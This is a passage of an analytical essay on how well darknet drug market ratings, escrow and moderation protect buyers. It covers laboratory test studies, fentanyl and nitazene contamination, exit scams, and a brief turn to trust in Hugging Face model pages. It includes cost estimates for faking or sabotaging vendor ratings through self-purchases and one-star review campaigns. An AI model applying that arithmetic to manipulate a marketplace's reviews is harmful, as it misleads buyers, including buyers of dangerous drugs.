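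Cuevas and Christin therefore ran a second test, using only what buyers could have seen at the time. Each week they tried to predict whether each vendor would leave within a month, leave within three months, or stay longer. Their models did badly at classifying individual vendors, partly because few leave in any given month. So they compared three groups of vendors: the fifth with the highest predicted risk, the fifth with the lowest ratings, and a random fifth.

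The model used sales, listings and review counts as well as ratings, and the group with the highest predicted risk disappeared soonest on all eight markets. On most markets, however, the lowest-rated vendors disappeared only slightly sooner than the random group, so avoiding them would have given a buyer little protection against a vendor about to vanish.

Ratings were no better at predicting which vendors would sell the most. Cuevas and Christin trained a model on seven markets to predict which quarter of the revenue ranking a vendor would end up in, then tested it on the eighth. Removing past revenue data cut accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, while removing reputation data cut it by less than one point.

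Removing both revenue and reputation data cut accuracy by 27 points, more than removing revenue alone. The extra drop may have come from the number of reviews rather than the scores. The reputation data included both, and the number of reviews is largely a count of sales, so it could have stood in for the missing revenue figures even if the scores were useless. Star ratings are also much easier to fake than a long sales record. The study explains the importance of early sales by the difficulty of faking such a record and of expanding a criminal business.

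### What it costs to ruin a rating

Cuevas and Christin calculated what it would cost to damage a vendor's rating by buying their cheapest product over and over and leaving one-star reviews. Their example is YOURDEALER, one of the largest vendors on Nemesis, who had an average of 4.99 from 742 reviews and sold something for $9. To bring the average down by one star, the attacker needs F reviews such that

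(4.99 × 742 + 1 × F) / (742 + F) = 3.99.

Solving this gives F = 742 / 2.99, or about 248 reviews, costing roughly $2,230. The paper gives 254 reviews and $2,286, but this small difference doesn't affect the argument.

The paper also predicts that the lost star would raise the vendor's hazard by 64%, which looks like a mistake. On Nemesis, an extra star multiplied the hazard by 0.36, a fall of 64%, so losing a star should multiply it by 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Both figures assume that bad ratings drive vendors out, but the data show only a correlation. Nobody has reported trying the attack, and a market's staff might notice 250 angry customers and delete their reviews.

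An attacker may not need to lower a vendor's rating by a whole star, because ratings are so close together. Twelve one-star reviews, costing $108, would lower this vendor's rating from 4.99 to just below 4.93, the average that Janetos and Tilly found on Agora. New vendors are even easier targets because they have fewer good reviews to dilute the bad ones.

Faking good reviews should be even cheaper, because vendors who buy from themselves lose only the market's commission. Silk Road at first took 6.23%, according to Bhaskar and colleagues, and at that rate 250 fake purchases of a $9 item would cost about $140. A vendor under attack could repair the damage the same way.

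Criticism outside the market seems to harm vendors less. Cuevas and Christin coded comments about Hansa's vendors on two Reddit forums and found that vendors with positive mentions had a 30% lower hazard, while negative mentions had no significant effect. Other users often disputed the complaints, so readers could not easily tell who was right.

### Why price and survival are weak evidence of quality

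Cuevas and Christin consider long-term success a good proxy for acceptable products. This is reasonable if "acceptable" means acceptable to customers, but long-term success is much less convincing as evidence about purity or contamination. In the Evolution study, the vendors who moved to Agora were apparently selling the same drugs as before, yet their prices fell by 9% and then recovered. The quality presumably hadn't changed, so the prices changed with how much buyers knew about the seller.

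Survival has a similar weakness, because vendors leave when they are arrested, retire or move to another market, as well as when customers desert them. A vendor who ships quickly, answers messages and consistently sells cocaine at half the advertised purity could also survive for a long time if buyers don't know what the advertised purity feels like.

Buyers do believe that the drugs are better. *Better Bang for the Buck?* (Munksgaard, Ferris and colleagues, 2023) used answers from 25,471 people in 33 countries who took the 2018 Global Drug Survey, a voluntary online questionnaire. Of these, 3,487 had bought from a darknet market in the past year, directly or through somebody else. The study matched them with people who had heard of the markets but never used them, and were similar in country, age, gender, nightlife habits and technology use.

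Respondents rated, on a scale from −2 to 2, how far they agreed that darknet drugs were purer, better value, more accurately weighed and cheaper than drugs from street dealers. Buyers' answers were 0.56 to 0.79 points more favourable than those of the matched non-buyers. Much of that gap comes from non-buyers who answered "don't know", which the study counted as neutral. Without those answers, the gap shrinks to between 0.31 and 0.46 points.

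Munksgaard and colleagues see this as evidence that darknet markets supply better drugs. It may be good evidence for weight and price, because buyers can check a gram on a kitchen scale and compare prices. It is weaker for purity, which most buyers have no means of measuring. The typical buyer in the survey had made only five purchases, and people who already expected good quality were presumably more likely to try these markets. The study does show how readily people extend their trust from a few sellers to a whole market.

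Bhaskar and colleagues go further and conclude that quality is substantially higher online than on the street. They compare the share of negative ratings online (0.9% to 3.2% for heroin and 1.4% to 3.8% for cocaine) with the share of rip-offs among drugs that undercover police bought on American streets (8.2% for heroin and 7.2% for cocaine). But the police had their purchases tested, while the online figures are based on customers' opinions. A bag of heavily diluted heroin that a customer gave five stars counts as a success in the online figures, even though a laboratory might have called it a rip-off.

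## Laboratory tests: what the drugs actually contained

Finding out what buyers received takes a chemical test. Most tests of darknet drugs come from drug checking services, which analyse samples that users send in and tell them the results. Police and researchers have also ordered drugs themselves and sent them to laboratories.

These tests measure identity, meaning whether a sample contains the advertised drug, and strength, meaning how much of the drug it contains. Strength is given as purity (the drug's share of a powder) or as milligrams per pill. Some tests also look for adulterants, substances that do not belong in the drug. Testing two orders from the same listing also shows consistency, meaning how closely the second order resembles the first. Studies of darknet drugs contradict each other less than their headlines suggest, because one headline may be about identity and another about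 adulterants.

### The right drug, and nothing but the drug

Energy Control, a Spanish non-governmental organisation, has tested drugs for users since 1999. In March 2014 it started a postal testing service for darknet buyers and advertised it on the forums of two markets, Silk Road 2.0 and Evolution. A sender paid 50 euros and received a report on the sample with advice on reducing the risks.

*Results of an international drug testing service for cryptomarket users* (Caudevilla, Ventura and colleagues, 2016) covers the 219 samples from the service's first year. In 200 of them (91.3%), the main result matched what the sender believed they had bought. Of the other 19, nine contained a different drug, seven contained an unexpected mixture, and the laboratory could not identify three. But only 141 samples (64.4%) contained the expected drug without any adulterant.

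Cocaine accounts for most of the gap between those two percentages. It made up 103 of the 219 samples, and about 40% of the cocaine samples contained levamisole, a deworming drug found in cocaine worldwide. The laboratory found no adulterants in the samples sent in as MDMA, LSD or cannabis.

A later Australian study appears to show much worse results. *Adulteration and substitution of drugs purchased in Australia from cryptomarkets* (2024), by Barratt, Ball, Wong and Quinton, examined 103 test results that appeared on the darknet forum Test4Pay between September 2022 and August 2023. Buyers had mailed their samples to a testing service in Vancouver. The advertised drug was the only notable ingredient in 65% of the samples, was mixed with something else in 14%, and was missing from 21%. RMIT's press release, *More than 1/3 illicit drugs sold on the dark web*, combines the last two groups and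 describes 35% of the drugs as "not what they said they were".

The studies almost agree on how many samples contained only the advertised drug, at 64% for Energy Control and 65% for Test4Pay. They differ more on how many contained the advertised drug at all, with or without other substances, at 91% and 79%. The quoted results "91% matched" and "35% were not what they said they were" use different measures, so a reader who saw only those would conclude that the markets had deteriorated badly.

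Even that difference may come from what people chose to send. In the Test4Pay results, samples sold as ketamine, the sedative alprazolam or the psychedelic 2C-B most often turned out to be something else entirely, while those sold as MDMA, methamphetamine or heroin consistently contained only the advertised drug. RMIT reports that of 19 samples sold as cocaine, four were pure, 13 were mixed with other ingredients and two contained no cocaine. An overall percentage therefore depends heavily on which drugs were tested, and the near-identical 64% and 65% are partly a coincidence.

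Australian police bought drugs directly, so there is no doubt about where the samples came from. They made 38 purchases from ten vendors between April 2016 and June 2017, and Barratt and colleagues report that 35 contained the advertised drug. Two powders sold as MDMA contained N-ethylpentylone, a different stimulant, and one order of cocaine was methamphetamine. The police laboratory did not routinely look for adulterants in samples under a gram, so the results don't show how many purchases contained only the advertised drug.

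Police chose the 38 purchases for operational reasons that they did not disclose to the researchers. Even if they had chosen at random, a match rate of 92% in a sample this small would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 97%.

New psychoactive substances, which imitate controlled drugs and are often not yet controlled themselves, had the worst results for identity. Jurásek and colleagues (2021, summarised by Barratt and colleagues) bought nine samples from six vendors on one darknet market, and only one contained the advertised substance. Ordinary websites also regularly mislabel these substances, so the market's ratings gave its buyers no apparent advantage. Nine samples from a single market are weak evidence, but a likely reason is that few customers have taken a new drug often enough to know what it should feel like.

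| Samples | Number | Contained the advertised drug | Contained only the advertised drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Control's first year (Caudevilla and colleagues) | 219 | 91% | 64% |
| Australian police purchases (Barratt and colleagues) | 38 | 92% | unknown |
| Test4Pay results, 2022–23 | 103 | 79% | 65% |
| New psychoactive substances (Jurásek and colleagues) | 9 | 11% | unknown |

Most of this research uses a low standard for what a drug "contained", so a powder with only a trace of cocaine passes, as does one that is nearly all cocaine.

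### Strength, weight and the second order

Six of the police purchases came from listings that stated a strength, and all six were weaker than advertised. Three orders from a single listing for 95% pure cocaine were 72% to 74% pure. Ecstasy pills advertised at 250 milligrams of MDMA contained 104, and pills advertised at 130 contained 70. The purchase closest to its advertised strength was a pill with 196 milligrams instead of 220, from a listing that claimed laboratory testing.

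Vaguer descriptions were no more useful. Cocaine that one vendor called pure tested at 95%, but three orders of cocaine that another vendor called the purest available tested at 58% to 66%. Methamphetamine advertised as "top shelf" was 69% to 80% pure, while the methamphetamine Australian police seized at the time averaged over 90%.

Vendors were much better at supplying the right weight, which their customers could check. In 26 of the 35 orders that contained the right drug, the weight or number of pills was within 10% of the amount advertised. Four orders were over by more than that and five were short, one of them by nearly 40%. Rhumorbarbe and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern in four samples they bought from Swiss vendors. All four contained the advertised drug and weighed slightly more than promised, but the vendors had exaggerated the purity.

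That doesn't prove the vendors lied about the rest, since they often don't know the purity either, and the six overstated purchases came from only three vendors. But honest guesses should sometimes be too low, and none of these were. Barratt and colleagues say the overstatements could be a sales tactic or ignorance.

The police also bought more than once from six listings, which gives rare evidence of how consistent each listing's purity was. Three orders from one cocaine listing in the same month were within two percentage points of each other. Another listing fell from 68% to 56% between April and May 2016. A methamphetamine listing stayed at 80% for three orders between July and the following March, then dropped to about 70% for the next two. Small changes over months are to be expected as vendors sell one wholesale batch and buy another.

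The purity of one heroin listing changed far more, falling from 73% to 18% within a month. If it had risen instead, a user accustomed to the weaker heroin who measured out the same amount would have taken four times the dose. A glowing review from the previous month would have made that mistake more likely.

Buyers who choose a listing for its high ratings rely on the goods staying the same, which Barratt and colleagues call an "untested assumption". Their results from six listings suggest that strength often varies between orders, though every repeat order contained the right drug. Rhumorbarbe and colleagues found similar purity in their one repeat purchase.

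Laboratory reports that vendors show to customers have the same weakness. When Energy Control learned that three groups of users were raising money to test vendors' drugs and publish the results, it asked them to post a notice that each result was valid only for the sample submitted. *Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion* also warns that independent testing used in this way can give people a false sense of security.

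### Fentanyl in heroin

Most adulterants do limited harm. Caffeine in a bag of heroin, for example, mainly wastes the buyer's money. But fentanyl is a synthetic opioid about 100 times as potent as morphine, and two milligrams is probably a fatal dose, based on an estimate from animal studies. Some of its chemical relatives, called analogues, are also extremely potent.

Energy Control tested 67 heroin samples from darknet markets between 2015 and March 2018. *Fentanyl and fentanyl analogues (1)* (Caudevilla, Carbón and colleagues, 2018) reports that 62 contained heroin, a match rate of 93%. Purity ranged from 2% to 89% and averaged about 39%. Only 29 samples were free of adulterants. Eleven contained a fentanyl analogue, most often ocfentanil, which Quintana and colleagues had already reported in darknet heroin in 2017. Some samples with ocfentanil contained no heroin.

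Ten of the eleven cases came from European vendors, at a time when fentanyl was still uncommon in European street heroin. Darknet buyers in Europe may therefore have been at greater risk from this contaminant, the most dangerous in any of the studies, than people who bought from a street dealer. Users who felt something odd were presumably more likely to send in a sample, so eleven cases in 67 could overstate how common the problem was. But it still occurred on markets where nearly every vendor had excellent ratings.

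The Test4Pay results included no fentanyl, and the heroin was clean, but one sample contained a nitazene, from another family of potent synthetic opioids. The Vancouver service identified ingredients with infrared light, which can miss small amounts. It also used test strips for fentanyl and for benzodiazepines, sedatives that include alprazolam.

Rating systems handle this kind of fault especially badly because a batch can be harmless to most users but deadly to a few, and the users who die can't leave reviews.

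### Darknet drugs compared with street drugs

Whether darknet drugs were better than street drugs depended on the drug.

Caudevilla and colleagues compared their first year of samples with those Energy Control had received from ordinary Spanish drug users. Darknet cocaine averaged 71.6% pure, against 48% for the Spanish samples, and 51.5% of the darknet samples contained only cocaine, against 14% of the Spanish ones. But most of the senders were not Spanish. About a quarter of all the samples came from Australia and a fifth from the United States. Some samples may not have come from darknet markets, since other websites had also shared the link. The researchers call for a matched comparison.

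A much larger Dutch study, *Purity, adulteration and price of drugs bought on-line versus off-line* (2017), used 32,663 samples that drug users in the Netherlands had bought between January 2013 and January 2016, 928 of them online. It found no large differences in purity. Ecstasy tablets bought online were slightly stronger, at 131 milligrams against 121, while MDMA powder was weaker, at 45% against 61%. Only powders of 4-fluoroamphetamine, a new stimulant, were less likely to be adulterated when bought online.

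Drugs bought online mostly cost more, though, by 10% to 23% depending on the drug. Munksgaard and colleagues' survey respondents thought darknet drugs were better value, but buyers in the Netherlands, at least, seem to have paid more online for roughly the same product. They may have been paying for convenience or to avoid the risk of meeting a dealer. The result is also weaker evidence about darknet ratings because, as The Outline reported, the online group mixed darknet markets with websites that anyone can find through Google.

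The largest comparison, *Comparison of strength and adulteration between illicit drugs obtained from cryptomarkets* (Coney, Peacock and colleagues, 2025), combined the records of Energy Control and the Dutch national testing service for 2016 to 2021. According to Filter's *Safer Drug Supply on the Dark Web?*, it included samples from darknet markets and offline sellers but excluded those whose senders had said only that they came from "the internet". That left 62,596 samples, of which 2,749 came from darknet markets.

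The study reports odds ratios adjusted for year and testing service. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of a result were twice as high for darknet samples as for offline ones, and a ratio below 1 means the darknet odds were lower.

| Drug | Darknet samples | Odds ratio: contains the drug | Darknet strength | Odds ratio: adulterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDMA tablets | 833 | 2.10 | lower | no clear difference |
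| MDMA powder | 522 | 2.64 | higher | 0.53 |
| Cocaine | 543 | 3.65 | higher | 0.66 |
| Amphetamine | 414 | no clear difference | lower | 1.54 |
| Methamphetamine | 35 | no clear difference | higher | no clear difference |
| LSD | 402 | 1.75 | no clear difference | 1.31 |

The identity figures make the difference look larger than it is. Suppose 95% of offline cocaine samples contained some cocaine, which is odds of 19 to 1. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 3.65 gives about 69 to 1, or 98.6%, a real improvement but of fewer than four samples in a hundred. The odds ratios for adulteration correspond to bigger changes because adulteration is more common. If half of offline samples were adulterated, the darknet share would be about 40% using the ratio for cocaine and about 61% using the one for amphetamine.

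The darknet's advantage was clearest for cocaine, which was more often genuine, stronger and less often adulterated. This fits Energy Control's earlier comparison with Spain. Darknet amphetamine was weaker and more often adulterated, the clearest failure among the drugs tested. Samples sold as LSD on the darknet were more likely to contain LSD but also somewhat more likely to contain something else, although that second difference is of borderline statistical significance.

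The results for MDMA deserve less weight. The earlier Dutch study found stronger tablets and weaker powder online, while Coney and colleagues found the reverse. The difference could arise because the studies covered different years and the earlier data included ordinary websites, or because of which vendors' products happened to reach the laboratories. On a poster about their study, Coney and colleagues acknowledge that a few vendors dominated and that the study counts all adulterants equally, regardless of amount or danger.

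### A demanding comparison group

More than half of the samples in the study by Coney and colleagues were MDMA tablets from offline sellers. Most of the world's MDMA comes from the Netherlands, Barratt told Filter, so Dutch users can buy it close to where it is made. Barratt expects that the same study in Australia or the United States would find more adulterated street drugs, and so a larger advantage for darknet markets.

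This is plausible, so the comparison may understate the darknet's advantage for buyers who live far from the source. It also makes the comparison weaker evidence about the effect of ratings. Suppose an Australian gets purer MDMA by ordering it from a Dutch vendor than by asking a local dealer. The vendor's location could explain the whole difference, because the MDMA has passed through fewer hands. In that case, the result would be the same if the market had no ratings.

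Users in the Netherlands and Spain can have their drugs tested, so street dealers there have some customers who know exactly what they bought. The darknet might compare more favourably with street markets where users have no access to testing.

Self-selection affects nearly all of these figures, and nobody knows in which direction. People who pay to test their drugs are probably careful and may choose better vendors, which would make darknet drugs look better than they are. Users may also test the samples that worry them, which would have the opposite effect. Caudevilla and colleagues feared that dealers were sending in their best products to obtain proof of quality. They checked the two markets' listings and forums every week and found no vendor using the reports that way, although a dealer could have tested a batch without mentioning it.

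Results for the same drug therefore vary widely from one set of samples to another. In a master's thesis that Barratt and colleagues cite, Torre Arce (2020) found adulterants in 34% of supposedly darknet cocaine. About half of the cocaine in Energy Control's first year was something other than cocaine alone, and the same was true of 15 of the 19 samples in the Test4Pay results. None of these figures establishes the rate for darknet cocaine in general.

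### The missing link to ratings

None of these studies compared a vendor's rating with what the laboratory found in that vendor's drugs, although that correlation matters most for judging a rating system. They therefore don't show whether a vendor with 4.98 stars sells purer cocaine than one with 4.80. Barratt and colleagues came closest by matching 23 of the police purchases to saved listings, but they used the listings only for vendors' purity claims. Drug checking services often know little more about a sample than what the sender thought it was.

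For a direct test, researchers would order the same drug several times from vendors with high, middling and low ratings, and have a laboratory analyse every sample without knowing who sold it. This would be hard to carry out because buying illegal drugs for research takes legal permission and money. It would also take many purchases because vendors' ratings are so close together.

Coney and colleagues suggest that customer reviews may encourage vendors to sell stronger drugs. The cocaine data fit this explanation, but amphetamine vendors collect the same kind of reviews, and their product was weaker than street amphetamine. One possible explanation is that buyers may not notice when caffeine replaces part of the drug, because caffeine is also a stimulant. Energy Control found caffeine in four of its first ten amphetamine samples. Even where reviews reward strength, they don't necessarily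 reward safety. An ecstasy pill that actually contained the advertised 250 milligrams would have pleased some reviewers, but it would have been much more dangerous than the one the police received.

As theory would predict, vendors were more reliable about the qualities that buyers can notice more easily. They usually supplied the right drug, if it was a familiar one, in about the right amount. They were much less reliable about its strength, keeping that strength the same from one order to the next, and what else was in the bag.

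The test results also give a rough guess at q, the chance that buyers detect a fault. In Energy Control's first year, 16 of the 219 samples (about 73 in every thousand) contained a different drug or an unexpected mixture. Bhaskar and colleagues' figures imply only one or two complaints about quality in every thousand darknet ratings. If all orders went wrong as often as the tested ones, buyers complained about quality in between one and three of every hundred cases where they received a wrong drug. Some buyers may have complained of a scam instead, but even if every scam complaint was about a wrong drug, the figure rises only to between 6 and 14 in a hundred.

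With q at 0.14, the threat of losing the business worth 1,000 in the earlier example would deter cheating only when the gain is below about 126, compared with 810 when buyers catch nine cheats in ten. The true q could be higher, because users may have sent in samples they already suspected, some vendors settle complaints privately, and disappointed customers can buy elsewhere without writing anything. It could also be lower for strength and contaminants, since a buyer is more likely to notice the wrong drug than a weak dose of the right one.

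## Case histories: how darknet markets policed themselves and failed

Buyers apparently missed most of the faults that laboratories found. Besides relying on ratings to catch faults, darknet market operators held payments, ruled on disputes, expelled vendors and banned some products. *Drug Cryptomarkets in the 2020s* (Horton-Eddison, Shortis and colleagues, 2021) compares these services to the ones legal markets offer. Ratings therefore deserve only part of the credit for whatever quality the markets achieved.

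### Escrow and moderators

Escrow holds back payment for the current order, so a vendor who ships nothing gains nothing, provided the buyer complains in time. It can therefore deter even a vendor who is about to quit and has little reason to fear that a bad rating will hurt future sales. In the honesty condition, escrow lowers g, the gain from cheating. Eschenbaum and Liebert give an example from a legal business, Airbnb, which holds a guest's payment until 24 hours after check-in.

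Escrow works much less well when the drugs arrive but are weak or contaminated. A buyer who doesn't notice the fault won't dispute the payment. If the buyer does complain, a moderator has to decide which of two anonymous people to believe without seeing the drug. Escrow can make up for a vendor's poor incentives, but it depends as much as ratings do on what buyers notice.

Moderators can also expel a vendor. Eschenbaum and Liebert doubt that this deters vendors much, because an expelled vendor can come back under a new name. Some markets made coming back more expensive. Incognito Market, which ran from October 2020 to March 2024, charged vendors an admission fee, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York (*"Incognito Market" Owner Sentenced To 30 Years*). Another market, Monopoly, vetted vendors in advance and charged them a monthly fee.

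### Customers who paid for tests

On the original Silk Road, some users complained that vendors were selling other chemicals as LSD. A group calling itself the LSD Avengers began buying from several vendors, testing what arrived and posting the results as reviews on the vendors' pages. TalkingDrugs' *Can Dark Net Drug Markets Reduce Drug Use Risk?* treats this as a success for grassroots regulation, but gives no test results from before and after the group started posting reviews.

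A little indirect evidence suggests that LSD on these markets was good. In 2013 and 2014, laboratories elsewhere were finding NBOMes, a family of synthetic hallucinogens that can cause severe poisoning, in paper doses sold as LSD. Caudevilla and colleagues report that Energy Control found none in the LSD that darknet buyers sent it over the following year. The Avengers may have helped, although Silk Road had closed by then and other explanations are possible.

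The Avengers tried to fix the weakest part of the rating system, the reviewers' knowledge. But volunteers had to pay for a test that benefited everyone, and their result counted for no more in a vendor's average score than five stars from a customer who liked the packaging. Each result also described a single purchase, and the next batch could be different. Energy Control's notice said that each result applied only to the sample submitted and was "not a guarantee of vendor or market". All three groups that published Energy Control's results posted the notice, and one of them appears to have been the Avengers.

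When Energy Control found fentanyl in heroin, it also warned users on public and darknet forums. Market administrators took down the listings and banned the vendors in response, according to Horton-Eddison and colleagues. Their paper doesn't give the number of vendors banned, and one of them, Fernando Caudevilla, oversees the testing. Still, the division of labour makes sense, because the outside laboratory had knowledge that customers lacked, but only the markets could punish vendors by banning them.

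That arrangement depends on the operator's cooperation. Silk Road's founder, Ross Ulbricht, paid Caudevilla $500 a week to answer users' medical questions, according to TalkingDrugs. An operator can stop paying for safety advice, and customers have no right to insist on it.

### Hydra and its laboratory rule

Hydra, a Russian market worth an estimated $1.3 billion, reportedly did the most to check its vendors. According to The Block (2021), a cryptocurrency news site, vendors had to keep more than 90% of their reviews positive and have independent laboratories test their products for purity. According to other accounts, Hydra used in-house testers and undercover test purchases.

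These accounts show that Hydra had a reputation for testing, and probably a written rule, but not how often anyone tested anything. The Block mentions that many openings on Hydra's job board were for chemists, but drug manufacturers hire chemists too. A testing rule is also good advertising for a market that earns money from sales. Better evidence would be laboratory results, or a count of vendors who failed and a record of what happened to them.

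The rules would have had weaknesses even if Hydra enforced them strictly. On the Western markets that Bhaskar and colleagues studied, about 95% of ratings were positive, so a 90% minimum would remove only vendors with unusually bad records. Vendors who submit their own samples can pick good ones. Undercover purchases avoid this problem, and if Hydra really made them regularly, they were probably the most valuable part of the system.

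US and German authorities closed Hydra in April 2022. Three months later, users and drug charities told The Moscow Times (2022) that purity had fallen and scams had increased as sales moved to the messaging app Telegram. This suggests that something about Hydra had protected buyers, but not necessarily the laboratory rule, because buyers lost the reviews, escrow and moderators at the same time. The closure also came soon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which could have disrupted supply.

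### Bans on fentanyl

Several markets banned fentanyl. Dream Market removed all its fentanyl listings and put the drug on the same forbidden list as assassinations and weapons of mass destruction. An official at Britain's National Crime Agency thought vendors and markets were acting out of moral concern about the number of deaths. Horton-Eddison and colleagues suggest that markets instead wanted to become less attractive targets for police, who were concentrating on fentanyl sellers. If that is right, the best-known safety rule on darknet markets was partly a product of law enforcement.

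Buyers could still find fentanyl elsewhere. Tochka, a market hosted in Russia, kept listing it for international delivery. Between 2021 and 2024, buyers on Nemesis placed more than 400,000 orders, including 17,000 for opioids such as fentanyl, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) press release *California Man Sentenced to Over 26 Years for Using the Dark Web* (2026). Undercover investigators also bought fentanyl on the Kingdom market, according to the inspector general's office of the US Social Security Administration (SSA OIG, 2026).

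An operator can also change the rules. In January 2022, Incognito's owner, Rui-Siang Lin, announced that vendors could sell opiates. That September, a 27-year-old from Arkansas died after taking pills that were bought there as oxycodone, a prescription opioid, but contained fentanyl. In November 2023, an undercover agent received "oxycodone" tablets from the site that were also fentanyl.

Nitazenes, which can be even more potent than fentanyl, are widely available too. *Price of Nitazenes for Sale on Cryptomarkets and Surface Web Shops* (Man, Barratt and colleagues, 2026) draws on listings collected from 34 English-language darknet markets twice a month between October 2021 and September 2024. At least one nitazene listing appeared on 29 of them. Few large markets, then, kept nitazenes out entirely, but the figure doesn't measure how well bans worked, because some of these markets may have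 had no rule against nitazenes and others may have removed the listings quickly.

However, new synthetic opioids made up less than 1% of the drug listings available to Australian buyers, according to *A Scoping Review of the Emergence of Novel Synthetic Opioids* (Mammoliti, Nielsen and Roxburgh, 2025).

A ban on listings also misses opioids sold under another name, because moderators can search listings for banned words but can't identify the drug in a pill without a laboratory. Nearly a third of the prices that Man and colleagues analysed were for 100 grams or more, far more than anyone would need for personal use, so many of the buyers were presumably dealers. Some of them may put nitazenes into pills or powders that they sell as something else. Mammoliti and colleagues cite 17 nitazene deaths in Australia, all of which investigators judged unintentional, and a patient who had bought what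 they thought was an OxyContin spray online, but which contained the nitazene metonitazene.

### Evolution's exit scam

In early 2015, traders regarded Evolution as a stable and professional market. In mid-March it stopped letting users withdraw their bitcoins, blaming technical difficulties, and froze the escrow accounts. Eschenbaum and Liebert found from forum discussions that traders took two or three days to start realising what was happening, and the site was gone within a week. The operators took about 130,000 bitcoins, then worth roughly $34 million.

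The operators stole their customers' money, and escrow made the theft larger because it gave them control of more of that money. The vendors had done nothing wrong, and their ratings had been as informative as those on any other market.

The temptation to steal was strong, as a rough calculation shows. Silk Road handled over $100 million a year at its height. At the 5% commission that Incognito later charged, a market of that size would earn about $5 million a year. The estimated $34 million that Evolution's operators took equals almost seven years of that income. Even if the estimate is three times too high, they took more than two years' worth, and few darknet markets last that long.

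Some operators resist the temptation. Agora's operators closed their market voluntarily and announced the closure in advance. But users could not have known beforehand that they would behave better than Evolution's.

### Hansa under police control

Dutch police secretly took over Hansa in the summer of 2017 and ran it for about a month. During that time AlphaBay, a larger market, disappeared, and many of its users, looking for somewhere safer, registered on the police-run Hansa.

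AlphaBay's users didn't know why their market had gone offline either. A week later, Fortune (2017) reported that many feared an exit scam, while others pointed to reports of arrests in Canada and Thailand. Some people threatened to publish the operators' identities, and others offered fake ways back into the site to steal users' information. It later emerged that police had closed AlphaBay.

After Hansa changed operators, vendors kept shipping and buyers kept rating them. The change gave vendors no reason to ship less reliably, so the scores remained about as useful for choosing a vendor as before. But a buyer's greatest risk was now that the new operator was collecting evidence, and no vendor's rating could reflect that.

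Checking the signature on the site's address might not have helped, because a signature proves only that the signer has the secret key, and police who arrest the operators may get the key from them.

The operation did little lasting damage to the trade. Horton-Eddison and colleagues report that sales across darknet markets recovered within a month of AlphaBay's closure and within weeks of Hansa's. Most buyers seem to have kept buying, even though they had just learned that they couldn't tell who was running a market.

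### Vendors with good records

Sheep Marketplace is an early example of trusted vendors turning on their customers. When it stopped withdrawals in late November 2013, its top vendors began scamming users, according to Gwern's *Silk Road 1*. Within days the market closed and its operators took more than 39,000 bitcoins. The theory of last sales predicts this, since the vendors' incentive to be honest ended with the site. But some vendors may only have stopped shipping because they couldn't withdraw any money, which would look the same to a buyer.

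A vendor can also sell dangerous goods for a long time without losing their reputation. In an indictment announced by the DEA, prosecutors allege that a group trading as YourVendorsSupplier sold counterfeit oxycodone containing fentanyl and metonitazene. Its profile showed more than 459 successful sales since May 2022 and advertised "quality, consistency, stealth, and speed". Some customers may have known that the pills were counterfeit. But if they thought they were buying oxycodone, they didn't know enough to review the pills accurately, because a strong opioid effect gave them little reason to suspect a different opioid.

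Sales counts and reviews may also be fake, because vendors can cheaply buy from themselves or demand five stars from customers who pay before the order ships. Ratings then give vendors an incentive to improve their reviews instead of their drugs.

The market's operator is best placed to catch fake sales, because it can see the deposits and the accounts behind each order, but it also earns a commission on every fake sale. Successful fake reviews look like ordinary ones, so outsiders can't easily count them.

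### The Abacus closure in 2025

Police seized Archetyp, a large European market, on June 16, 2025, and many of its users moved to Abacus. By late June, Abacus users were reporting problems with withdrawals. The administrator, known as Vitro, blamed the new arrivals and an attack flooding the site with traffic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Abacus Market Shutters After Exit Scam, Say Experts*. The site went offline in early July.

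*Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*, by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, describes Abacus as the largest Western darknet market that accepted bitcoin. TRM Labs thinks the operators probably ran off with the money, but considers it possible that police had covertly seized the site. Customers who lost their deposits couldn't tell whether the operators had cheated them or police had replaced the operators.

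Users were suspicious of Vitro's excuses, with good reason after ten years of exit scams. But a sudden rush of customers can cause real technical problems, so the warning signs were ambiguous. They also came too late, because users only learned they couldn't withdraw their money when they tried.

### Why ratings cannot vouch for the operator

Customers can learn from one another's experience with a vendor who makes many sales. But a market operator who plans an exit scam steals everything once, at the end, and until then can have the same record as an operator who never steals.

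The operator also stores the reviews, calculates the averages and decides which complaints to delete, so a buyer who doesn't trust the operator has no reason to trust a vendor's score of 4.99. Independent forums can help by collecting complaints the operator would prefer to hide. But forum users, like buyers, usually see only the public side of the site, and a market taken over by police can look normal to them.

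Incognito shows how uncertain the operator's incentives are. Lin's site sold more than $105 million of drugs in about 41 months, so its 5% commission averaged around $130,000 a month before costs. When Lin closed it in March 2024, he stole at least $1 million of users' deposits, about eight months' commission. On those figures, an operator who expected to stay in business for another year would have earned more by staying honest. Lin may have expected the end to come sooner, or the theft may have been larger than prosecutors could prove. He also threatened to publish buyers' and vendors' records unless they paid him, a further source of income that no rating had warned them about.

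Markets have tried to reduce how much users have to trust the operator. After the FBI seized Silk Road, more of its successors adopted multi-signature escrow. In the usual version, the buyer, the vendor and the market each hold a key, and any two of them can release the money. The market can settle a dispute by siding with one party, but it can't take the payment alone. This protection fails if the operator is secretly the vendor, because the operator then holds two of the three keys.

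White House Market required users to encrypt their messages and orders, so police who seized the site would learn less. Monopoly let customers order without opening an account, which left less information for anyone to steal or seize, but also meant that administrators could not message customers to warn them about dangerous drugs. Selling directly through a chat app removes the operator almost entirely, but also removes most of buyers' protection against vendors, including independent reviews and the threat of expulsion.

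Hugging Face is easier to trust than a darknet market, because it holds no deposits and courts can reach it. But a model's likes, download counts and scan results appear on the same site that supplies the file. Somebody who gained enough control over the site could alter the file and leave all of these unchanged, and the 2026 breach of Hugging Face showed that outsiders can get in. Users can protect themselves against this only with a check that doesn't depend on the site, such as verifying the file's signature with a key they got from the publisher elsewhere.

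## Measurements of model hubs: what popularity and documentation record

Even if nobody tampers with a model's page, the figures on it may have little to do with the model's safety. This depends largely on who can add to the figures and what those people know about the model.

### How Hugging Face counts likes and downloads

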